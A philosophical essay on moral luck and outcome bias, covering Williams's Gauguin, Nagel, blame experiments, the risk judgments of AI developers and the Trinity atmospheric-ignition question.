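Dan-Cohen (2008) argues in *Luck and Identity* that the successful Gauguin cannot regret leaving because painting has come to define who he is. If he had stayed in France and become a bank teller, that bank teller would have been someone else in the sense that matters here, so wishing for that life would be as incoherent as wishing he had been Lloyd George. But Dan-Cohen denies that this justifies Gauguin's leaving, because being unable to regret something is not the same as approving of it.

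Lang describes an example from R. Jay Wallace in which a fourteen-year-old girl has a child, who grows up in hardship because its mother is so young. She could have foreseen that she would love the child and so, when she was older, be unable to regret her decision, but that does not show that the decision was right. Luck plays almost no part in her case, and if her lack of regret cannot justify her choice, it is hard to see why Gauguin's should justify his.

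### The lorry driver

Williams had another reason for thinking that people are tied to the results of their actions more closely than their faults would explain. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels agent-regret, which even a passenger in the cab does not. Part of this feeling is the thought that he himself might have acted otherwise. Friends will rightly try to comfort him by helping him see the accident more as the passenger does, but they would have doubts about him if he came to see it that way too easily.

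Williams proposed a test of whether the driver feels agent-regret or only thinks he ought to bear the cost. In it, someone else has already paid the insurance premiums, and the insurer compensates the child's family. If knowing this would settle the driver's unease, he was only concerned with who should pay. If he still feels he must do something for the family himself, he feels agent-regret.

Sussman shows how odd this is in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*. We expect the driver to apologise, and we would answer that there is nothing to forgive. Yet we would think something was wrong with him if he had reached that conclusion himself and said nothing. Sussman thinks conventional moral theories can explain some of this, because an irrational feeling can still be a virtue. But he ultimately accepts agent-regret as a rational attitude, distinct from remorse, which involves fault, and from the regret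 a bystander might feel. *Relation-Regret and Associative Luck* (2022) extends the idea to people who feel pain over harm that someone close to them caused, such as a mother whose son caused an accident.

Brian Rosebury had suggested a simpler explanation, that what looks like regret without fault may be a reasonable suspicion of fault. A driver can almost never be certain that he did everything he could. Perhaps he could have driven a little more slowly or kept closer to the centre of the road. This probably explains much of what real drivers feel. But if a camera recording proved that nobody could have stopped in time, the driver's suspicion should disappear, and most people would still not expect him to feel the same as his passenger.

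Even if agent-regret is rational, it gives limited support to the claim about Gauguin. The driver wishes he had not been on the road that day, although he was justified in driving. Gauguin is supposed to have no such wish if he succeeds. Lang questions this, because if a blameless driver feels agent-regret, a man who left his family on purpose has, if anything, more reason to feel it. Williams can answer that people sometimes regret the bad effects of a choice without wishing, all things considered, that they had chosen differently. But then the suffering of Gauguin's family still counts against him after he succeeds, and we need some reason to think the success outweighs it.

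### What his family may still say

Williams thought that even a successful Gauguin would have no right to demand that his family accept his justification, and that if he failed, he would have no justification to offer them. Nagel took this as a sign that the justification isn't moral. If success determines Gauguin's deepest feelings but can't justify him to other people, those feelings need not be moral, and the story doesn't show that morality depends on luck.

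Williams replied that Nagel was too quick to assume that nobody can justifiably complain, on moral grounds, about a morally justified act. Examples from politics suggest that people sometimes can. A politician may cheat some people to achieve something that the rest of us have good reason to welcome. The people cheated may properly reject the justification that we accept, and it would be patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture.

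This concession makes the view more humane, but it also weakens it, because the very people the gamble harmed need not accept that it was justified. A visitor to a gallery may accept Gauguin's justification while Gauguin's wife rejects it, and on Williams's account neither need be mistaken.

Williams allowed that the justification might not be a moral one, because his target was a picture of morality that he associated above all with Kant. On that picture, moral worth is equally available to everyone, however unlucky they are in other ways, and it matters more than anything else. Gauguin's success presents a dilemma for people who accept this. If it justifies him morally, moral justification depends on luck. If it justifies him in some other way, and we are glad that he went, then morality doesn't always matter most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that morality could be very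 important without being supreme, and that our gratitude for the paintings may be misguided.

In a 1993 postscript, Williams clarified his target by separating ethics from morality. He used "ethics" for any scheme that regulates people's relations with one another through informal sanctions and internalised attitudes, and "morality" for one local version of this, which puts special weight on resisting luck and tends to express its conclusions as obligations. He doubted that someone whom everybody shuns and despises, and who despises himself, would get much comfort from hearing that these reactions were not moral ones.

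The postscript also says that retrospective justification arises outside ethics, wherever people reason about what to do. *Ethical Diachronicity, Metaethical (Non-)Factualism, and the later Wittgenstein* (Humphries, 2025) quotes an assumption that Williams thought was badly wrong, that if more rational thought could not have changed a result of my action, I should regard the result as I would a natural event or the result of someone else's action. The lorry driver is good evidence for Williams here, but regarding a death as partly one's own is very different from being unjustified because of it.

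### Trivial or false

The distinction between what is right relative to the facts and what is right relative to the evidence suggests a quick objection. Williams might mean that success justifies Gauguin's choice relative to the facts, but nobody disputes that luck affects this sort of justification. If he means that success justifies the choice relative to the evidence, he cannot be right, because nothing that happens in Tahiti can change what Gauguin had reason to believe when he left France. In *On Moral Luck*, Dempsey credits a version of this objection to a 2022 work by Heuer and tries to answer it.

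Dempsey suggests that some justifications do not cite reasons for acting. If you ask me to justify a terrible chess move, I can say that the rules allow it, although that was no reason to make it. Williams might therefore have had in mind a kind of justification that falls outside both halves of the objection. But he needs a justification that depends on the outcome, and the chess example doesn't provide one. The rules allowed the move before I made it, and they would have allowed it whether I went on to win or lose.

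Dempsey's political example is better. A politician in a corrupt country gives building contracts to mafia-backed firms because she cannot otherwise win the election and clean up the government. If she then carries out the reforms, she can tell the voters that she joined in the corruption only to end it. If she becomes as corrupt as everyone else, she can hardly say that, and her earlier good intentions do little to justify what she did.

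It is less clear that luck makes the difference. Voters can blame a politician who becomes corrupt in office for the choices she made there, and her conduct is also evidence of how serious she was when she made the deal. To isolate luck, we should compare two equally sincere reformers who make the same deal and govern equally honestly, but one's reforms pass and the other's fail by a single vote. The first achieves more through the deal, but that leaves open whether she was more justified in making it, which was the original question.

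### Attempts to repair the argument

If success gives Gauguin a third kind of justification, we should be able to say what it consists in. Lang considers several possibilities and finds a problem with each. The value of the paintings cannot explain why Williams treats an injured Gauguin differently from an untalented one, since neither produces great paintings, and Anna Karenina was never going to produce anything of the kind. Self-fulfilment suits Anna better, but it would also justify a contented bad painter.

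The most promising suggestion is that success transforms Gauguin's outlook, so that he comes to endorse both what he did and how he did it. Lang tests this with a Gauguin who fails, is miserable for a while, and then decides that the attempt was worth it anyway, so his outlook changes without success. A defender of ordinary morality can also say that neither Gauguin has escaped moral criticism, and that both only give it less weight than they once did.

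In *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, Salow defends a more modest view. He holds that Gauguin's departure was wrong and remains wrong, but that Gauguin should not feel remorse for it if art has come to have a genuine claim on him that it lacked before. More tentatively, Salow adds that other people should not blame him. He compares Gauguin with a couple who can adopt one of two boys. Bob will have a miserable life if they don't adopt him, while Alfred will manage reasonably well without them, but they choose Alfred for a bad reason, his cute smile. Years later they love Alfred as their son, his welfare rightly has special weight for them, and they are extremely glad that they chose him.

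According to Salow, what the couple have reason to value has changed. He contrasts this with merely learning how things turned out. In one variation, Gauguin takes his family's savings to Las Vegas, bets everything on zero at roulette and wins. He is glad of the money but feels sick about the risk he took, and winning does not make blame or remorse inappropriate. In another variation, Gauguin discovers a great talent and a love of art in Tahiti, but then a rare illness stops him from painting. Salow thinks this man can still approve of his decision, given what he knew at the time and what he now values.

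This is the most plausible of the repairs, but it gives up a good deal of what Williams wanted. It could help the sick painter even though he has no success, so success is no longer the only thing that could help him. Salow's suggestion about blame also fits badly with Williams's concession that the family's complaints are justified. The repair also doesn't help someone whose gamble merely pays off. If an AI laboratory releases a model that might be dangerous and the model turns out to be safe, its executives have learned only the outcome of their gamble.

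### Chamberlain, the Decembrists and the American founders

Nagel rejected Williams's conclusion about Gauguin, but he thought results could settle the moral verdict on public gambles. Besides the Decembrists, he discussed Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Nagel says that if Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Munich would not be the great moral disaster that made him notorious.

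He also imagined that the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat and harsher repression. Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, and they might not even have regretted it on the way to the scaffold. But they would have had to blame themselves for the harm they had helped bring on their compatriots, particularly since peaceful reform might have worked in the end. Susan Mendus takes a kinder view of a failed Gauguin. She thinks he would still have reason to believe that it was worth trying.

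In both of Nagel's examples, part of the verdict does not depend on the outcome. Chamberlain betrays the Czechs even if Hitler dies, and the founders' attempt is noble even if they hang. Someone who thinks that results never affect blame could accept this and say that the rest of the verdict only describes how much harm followed. Nagel disagrees, because he thinks that when a person acts in such cases, "how things turn out determines what he has done".

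Nagel's evidence is that rebels like the Decembrists, or anyone watching them, can say in advance what the verdict will be for each outcome. If they can, the later judgment isn't just a change of mood brought on by winning or losing. Nagel applied the same test to Gauguin. If the painter's later judgment were a moral one, he could have said when he left that success would justify him and failure would make the act unforgivable. Nagel did not think Williams had shown that the judgment was moral.

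Stating in advance which outcome would justify a gamble doesn't tell anyone whether to take it, though. One rebel leader may have an even chance of winning and another a chance of one in a thousand, yet both can truthfully say that victory would justify them and defeat would not. To decide whether to revolt, they need to weigh the odds, or whatever they have in place of odds. A critic can hold them to account for how they weighed them without waiting for the result of the battle.

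Nagel made an exception for acts too bad or too risky for any result to justify. Applying it requires a judgment of this kind, but he gave no test for how much risk is too much. Any test has to apply to the risk as it stood when the person acted, because otherwise every act that turned out well would pass.

Williams recognised a similar limit in the case of a trustee who invests children's money in a high-risk scheme. The trustee may take that risk with his own money but not with theirs, even if all the profits would go to them, and Williams says that success would not even begin to remove the objection. It is hard to see why success should do more to justify Gauguin. The trustee at least meant the children to have the profits, whereas Gauguin staked his family's welfare on a career he wanted for himself.

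## The surgeon experiment: how results colour judgments of decisions

Psychologists have tested whether people can set aside what they have since learned and judge a gamble by the risk at the time. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate medical decisions and bets after reading how each had turned out.

In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

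On a simple count of expected years, the decision to operate looks good. Without the operation, the man can expect ten more years in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of about fifteen years without pain, or 13.8 years on average. Baron and Hershey chose an 8% risk of death because it made the decision seem difficult in pilot tests.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to judge the quality of the thinking behind each decision. In one case, they gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

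Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. One was unsure, and seven said no, even though all seven had rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had not taken results into account, but their ratings showed that all four had.

The students might have suspected that the physician had performed the operation badly or had information they lacked. A later experiment with 29 people ruled out both explanations by stating that the physician did not perform the operation and had no further information. The effect was smaller but remained, at 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. People also predicted that physicians whose decisions had turned out well would be more competent in future. One participant who thought results should count wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

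Bets leave even less room for hidden information. In another experiment, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300 on a fair roulette wheel. On the same 60-point scale, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

The last experiment compared lucky choices with better-reasoned ones. Students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 whenever a red card came up. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one condition, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many more red cards. Yet when the classmate won both times,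 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 less, although this classmate had reasoned better.

### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the man lived and 0.45 when he died. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 when the patient made the decision himself. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

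Nearly all the students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that results should not count, but only 44 people in the replication said so. Those 44 still showed the bias (0.64). The average answer in the replication was above 4 on a five-point scale where 5 meant that results should definitely count. Perhaps most people do believe that results should count, or perhaps they were defending the rating they had just given. Either way, it is hard to see what the man's death could reveal about the quality of the decision when the reader already knows the odds and everything the physician knew.

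Neither experiment included people who were not told the result, so we can't tell whether the death lowered the physician's rating or the survival raised it. If the death lowered it, the executives of the AI laboratory with two futures would likewise get too much blame after a catastrophe, and if the survival raised it, they would get too much credit when no catastrophe happened.

### Hindsight bias

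Baron and Hershey stated the odds so that the result could not change how likely a death seemed. In ordinary life nobody supplies the odds, and people who know the result also tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff described situations to people, told some of them what had happened next, and asked those people to guess what probability others who did not know the outcome would give it. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities given by people who did not know it.

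This is hindsight bias, which differs from outcome bias. A survivor of the catastrophic future who says that anyone could have seen it coming may be showing hindsight bias. Another survivor would be showing outcome bias if they knew everything the executives knew, agreed that the chance of catastrophe had looked like one in a thousand, and still thought the release a worse decision because the catastrophe happened. The same person can show both biases, since a bad result can make the earlier danger look larger and then count against the decision a second time.

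### Judging one person or two

Most of these people judged a single decision, or matched decisions some distance apart in a long questionnaire. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested how people judge a lucky and an unlucky person when comparing them directly. Their case closely resembles Nagel's example of the baby in the bath. Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside the bath while she answers the phone, and comes back after five minutes to find him drowned. Beth does the same, and finds her son where she left him.

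One group of 196 people read about only one of the mothers. Another group of 95 read about both and rated each. The table shows how far the drowning shifted ratings, in standard deviations, and the share of the second group who gave the two mothers identical ratings.

| Judgment | Effect when people read one case | Effect when people read both | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
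| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Most people who compared the mothers thought them equally blameworthy. The result held up in a different story, in which a toymaker uses paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination without testing it. In one version three children die, and in the other none do. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally.

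Nagel and Moore both started from the observation that people blame the unlucky driver more. If most people stop blaming him more when they see both drivers together, the observation gives less support to the view that the unlucky driver deserves more blame. Kneer and Machery go further and conclude that the philosophical puzzle of resultant luck does not arise, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The majority could be mistaken, and some of the arguments on each side, such as Hartman's analogy of the three assassins, don't depend on what most people think about the drivers.

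People who see only one case blame the unlucky person more, apparently because the bad outcome makes the risk look larger and so makes the person look more careless. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people how likely an accident had been. Those who read about Anna put the chance at 59% on average, and those who read about Beth at 47%. Both groups attributed similar knowledge and beliefs to the mother, but those who read about Anna agreed more strongly that she should have realised an accident was likely. In the toymaker story, the extra blame for the unlucky man (0.33) was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for perceived risk and negligence.

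People made their moral judgments before they answered the questions about risk, which weakens this evidence. Someone who had just condemned the toymaker might have raised their estimate of the danger to justify the judgment. A stronger test would change the perceived risk and see whether blame changes with it.

### Changing the perceived risk

Kneer and Skoczeń ran such a test in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, a series of ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, Ms Russel runs a strawberry farm and houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She decides against flood protection this year and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

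Among people who read only one ending, the deaths raised ratings of the chance of a flood by 0.66 standard deviations, of negligence by 0.61 and of blame by 0.70. Kneer and Skoczeń then tried three ways of reducing the effect. Asking people to estimate the chance of a flood before they learned the ending made little difference, and the effect on blame was still 0.56. Showing people both endings and telling them which one had happened worked better, cutting the effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 in that experiment.

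In the most direct test, an expert witness stated that there had been a 5% chance of a flood. People then saw Ms Russel as about equally negligent whether or not the workers died. The outcome's effect on blame fell to 0.38, roughly half its original size. In a second story, about a driver who speeds through a junction, expert testimony reduced the effect on blame less, from 0.52 to 0.40.

So hindsight explains a good part of the extra blame, though probably not all of it. Some of the rest may be the kind of outcome bias Baron and Hershey found. Some may be hindsight that the expert failed to remove, because more than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above the 5% they had just read.

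No expert could defensibly supply such a figure for the AI laboratory. Baron and Hershey tested a mild version of this problem. In some of their cases, one hospital study put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to prefer either. The outcome bias was no larger than when the risk was a definite 8%. But experts disagree far more widely about the risk of catastrophe from AI, which leaves much more room for people who know the result to infer from it what the odds must have been.

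### Blame, wrongness and punishment

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2008 that people make moral judgments by two different processes. They judge whether an act was wrong mainly by what the person thought and intended, but when they decide on blame or punishment, they also consider the harm the person caused. If that is right, people could agree that two drivers acted equally wrongly and still put more blame on the one who caused more harm.

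Kneer and Machery's results support the idea of two processes, but in their results blame followed the same pattern as wrongness, while punishment followed a different one. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that wording may explain the discrepancy, since Cushman asked about "blame" and the later studies asked how "blameworthy" someone was. That would make sense if people take "blame" to be about how they would react and "blameworthy" to be about what the person deserves.

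Other studies also find that results affect blame less than punishment. In an experiment by Nobes and Panagiotaki, 300 people read about someone with a bat or a gun who kills a suspected intruder. The dead man turns out to be a burglar or a family friend. His identity only slightly affected people's judgments, which depended much more on how negligent they thought the killer had been. In the second study of *They should have known better*, 341 people judged a driver. The outcome had a fairly slight effect on blame, mostly because people inferred more negligence when it was bad. But most participants gave severe punishments when, and only when, the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad.

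That is close to Nagel's formula of fault multiplied by harm, which seems to describe people's views on punishment better than their views on blame. Even when Kneer and Skoczeń's participants compared two farm owners side by side, only 49% gave them the same punishment. An AI executive whose model caused a disaster could therefore expect a much harsher penalty than a lucky counterpart, even from people who thought the two equally blameworthy.

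### Experiments about AI developers

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 159 people to judge the user, the system and the developer in a case where an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the developer had found in its own tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not run the tests. People blamed the developer about equally in both.

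The two versions also differed in what the user did. In the version with the ignored tests, the user ordered the hacking, while in the other the user only asked the system to make money. The malicious user may have drawn attention away from a developer who would otherwise have looked worse, so the result doesn't clearly show that people think ignoring a warning is no worse than failing to look for one.

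In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked for a new division. The system's share often went to the victim or the user instead of entirely to the company that had deployed it.

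In both experiments the harm always occurs, so they can't show how people would judge a developer who took the same risk and was lucky. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy varied the result in a study of car warning systems, and found that the responsibility people assigned to an AI-powered system depended on whether its warning prevented the accident. But they asked about the system and the human user, not the company that built the system. Applying the findings about luck to AI developers still means extrapolating from judgments of physicians, mothers and farm owners.

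### When a result is evidence about the person

Kneer and Machery note that several writers, including Brian Rosebury, have suggested that a result may still be legitimate evidence of what a person knew or believed. For example, someone who hears only that a driver has hit a child, and nothing about his speed or brakes, has some reason to suspect that he was careless.

Baron and Hershey also allow that a bad result is a fair clue to how good a decision was if the decider knew a good deal that the person judging it doesn't. But the result adds nothing if the judge already has all the decider's information. Participants in their experiments had all of that information, which is why Baron and Hershey call the effect a bias.

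An example with invented figures shows how strong such a clue can be. Suppose that there are 200 AI builders, half of them careful and half reckless, and that outsiders cannot tell which are which. A careful builder has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one has a 20% chance. (A world with 200 chances of catastrophe would not last long, but the large number makes the arithmetic easier.)

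We would expect 5 catastrophes from the careful builders and 20 from the reckless ones. So if all we know about a builder is that it caused a catastrophe, the probability that it was reckless rises from 50% to 80% (20 out of 25). Of the 175 builders that cause no catastrophe, 80 are reckless, so learning that a builder caused none lowers the probability only to about 46%.

In this example a catastrophe is strong evidence of recklessness, but its absence is only weak evidence of care, because most reckless builders avoid one too. The contrast is sharper when catastrophes are rarer. With chances of 0.1% and 0.4%, a catastrophe still raises the probability of recklessness to 80%, but its absence lowers it only to 49.9%. Taking a safe release as proof that the builders were careful is therefore a much bigger mistake than suspecting them after a catastrophe.

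Suspicion after a disaster can still fall on careful builders. Of the 25 builders who caused catastrophes, 5 were careful, and punishing all 25 alike would be unjust to those 5. The remedy is to find out more about what each builder did. If an investigator has read a laboratory's records and is 95% sure that it was careful, then on the original figures a catastrophe should raise the investigator's estimate of recklessness from 5% to only about 17%. If the investigator were certain that the laboratory was careful, the catastrophe should not change the estimate at all.

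Readers of the story of the two futures are in that last investigator's position, so they learn nothing more about the executives from the catastrophe. A survivor who had never seen the safety team's report could reasonably suspect the executives of worse. That suspicion is a reason to investigate them, but it can't show that they deserve more blame than they would have in the benign future.

People can also learn about the risk itself from a result. Drawing a red card from an unknown deck is a reason to expect more red cards. A first catastrophe would likewise be a reason to think that similar models are dangerous, and a laboratory that released one the following year would have less excuse. But the catastrophe would not show that the first laboratory should have known of the danger. Kneer and Machery point out that criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by how probable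 the harm was when the person acted, not by how probable it looks afterwards.

### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event in which serious harm was possible and little or none occurred. Beth's five minutes on the phone were a near miss, and so was the lucky toymaker's decision not to test his paint. Most people recognise this when they can compare Beth with Anna. In real life there is usually no such comparison, and people see only that Beth's son was unharmed.

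Even professionals can judge a mistake in their own kind of work less harshly when it did no harm. Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 study by Terence Mitchell and Laura Kalb, in which nurses read about lapses such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. The outcome affected how likely the nurses thought the harm had been and how responsible they held the nurse who made the mistake. Baron and Hershey note that some of this may have been sensible inference, because a patient who stayed in bed might have been more alert. But the rail was down in either case, and a hospital that investigated such lapses only after a fall would miss most of its chances to prevent one.

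There is similar evidence from sport, where people have a strong incentive to learn from their mistakes. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and gave them little information. Coaches have almost as much reason to reconsider their strategy after winning by one point as after losing by one.

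Baron and Hershey remark that "we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry" into policies that turned out well. In the example of the invented builders, neglecting near misses in this way could lead us to misjudge who is reckless. Suppose that reckless builders have four times as many near misses as careful ones, just as they have four times as many catastrophes. A near miss should then raise the probability that a builder is reckless from 50% to 80%, as a catastrophe would. Someone who records only that no catastrophe occurred would instead lower it to about 46%.

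## The Trinity test: a feared catastrophe that did not happen

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, some of its physicists had seriously asked whether such an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Physicists now know that it could not, so Trinity was not a near miss, unlike Beth's five minutes on the phone. But the people who went ahead lacked today's knowledge, so whether they chose well depends on how good their reasons were at the time.

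### How the worry arose and how physicists answered it

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met at Berkeley and discussed whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make hydrogen fuse and so set off a far larger explosion. Edward Teller asked whether it might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, recalled that Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe said he meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of his main arguments for giving the group a separate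 place to work.

Atomic nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires an extremely hot gas. An atomic bomb briefly heats a small region of air to very high temperatures. If some of the nitrogen there fuses, the energy released could heat the neighbouring air and make more nitrogen fuse. But the hot region also loses energy, mainly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away.

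Bethe (1946) explained to the public why a nuclear bomb does not ignite the surrounding air or water. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material, which keeps the air or water around it down to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees. Even in a star, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon nuclei takes millions of years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning only because their enormous bulk traps the radiation, whereas the small volume heated by a bomb cools almost at once.

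At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail. In their report, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. They assumed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone had reason to expect. Even with these assumptions, radiation losses exceeded the energy from fusion at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. According to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the most dangerous temperatures would require bombs much larger than any then under consideration.

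The report ends less confidently, with the statement that the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". But the report dates from August 1946, more than a year after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, so the project probably had much of the argument before the test, though exactly how much is unclear.

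### Compton's "three in a million"

In many accounts, Compton let the work continue because the chance of ignition was below three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl S. Buck about a conversation with Compton. In her account, which AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes, Compton said that he would have stopped if the chances had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million means roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

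Later writers often misstate the risk Buck described, which was three in a million. Horgan and a Guardian report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk*, both give the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

AI Impacts argues that Compton probably did accept such a limit, because he never disputed the article before he died in 1962. But his silence is weak evidence, and his own recollections suggest that he did not. CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself* quotes him as telling Oppenheimer that "these bombs must never be made" unless the physicists could firmly rule out igniting the air or the oceans. That condition includes no number and is stricter than Buck's.

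It is also unclear what calculation could have produced her figure. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the rates at which energy is gained and lost, which gave a ratio, not a probability. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe's memory wasn't perfect either, since he placed the interview in about 1947. Still, the three in a million figure comes from a second-hand report of a conversation held fourteen years after the test, and citing it as the risk the project calculated would be a mistake.

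Bethe also objected to giving a probability at all, writing in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right in the sense that a bomb of a given design either can ignite the air or can't. But someone who doesn't know which is true can still have stronger or weaker evidence. Bethe himself was more cautious just after the war, when he told a Senate committee, according to Time, that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

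### The case for the test and the case against it

The physicists who approved the test had a good argument that the air would not burn. Several of the best of them had examined the question, including Teller, who had raised it and soon accepted Bethe's answer. Bethe said the argument did not stretch existing theory very far, because the particles in the heated air would have less energy than those physicists routinely studied in laboratories. Even with the strongest possible unknown effect of the kind that worried him most, a chain reaction remained impossible by many powers of ten.

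There were also strong reasons to test the bomb. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) explains that explosives had to compress its plutonium core evenly, and that few scientists trusted the design without a full trial. If the bomb failed over enemy territory, the enemy might recover the plutonium.

Critics can reply that the original reason for taking the risk no longer applied by the time of the test. Compton had weighed ignition against "the slavery of the Nazis", but Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity. The war with Japan continued, and according to Carr, officials wanted President Truman to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. These were serious reasons not to wait, but delaying the test a few months to take more measurements would no longer have risked letting Hitler get the bomb first.

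Not everyone in the project thought the matter was closed. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) reports that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, forbade the test unless the scientists declared the risk zero, and that Enrico Fermi thought the atmosphere was unlikely to ignite but worried about undiscovered phenomena. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the danger had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had extrapolated further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier evidence look weaker. Fermi also offered bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, though Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension.

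In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) praises the scientists for investigating the danger at all, but criticizes the conditions in which they did it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the people checking whether the bomb was safe to build badly wanted it for their country. He suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and had a separate group of physicists analyse the problem from scratch, both in secret.

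A second group would have been useful because an argument that a risk is tiny can be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of ignition is one in a trillion if the calculation is sound and one in 1,000 if it contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of such a mistake is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. An independent check might reduce that risk, but refining the original calculation would hardly change it.

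How much checking is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer's Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn't the First*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno recalls Richard Rudner's argument that scientists always make a value judgment when they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough given the harm an error would cause. Moreno applies this to Trinity and adds that nobody asked the planet's inhabitants for permission.

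Trinity's planners took more visible precautions against a smaller danger, the radioactive fallout they expected. Carr describes an evacuation unit of 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, and a press release prepared in advance that would have blamed the evacuation on exploding gas shells. Evacuation could not have protected anyone if the atmosphere had caught fire, so for that danger the planners relied entirely on the calculation.

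The physicists were probably justified, on the evidence they had in July 1945, in believing that the air would not ignite. Their decision to act on that belief without an independent check is harder to defend, because a mistake would have killed everyone and the race with Germany was over. Someone could fairly criticize that decision while agreeing that they were right about the physics, and the criticism would be just as fair if the bomb had never exploded.

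### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to release about 5 megatons, equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT. According to Ord, the fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. The other form, lithium-7, contributed more than lithium-6, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted.

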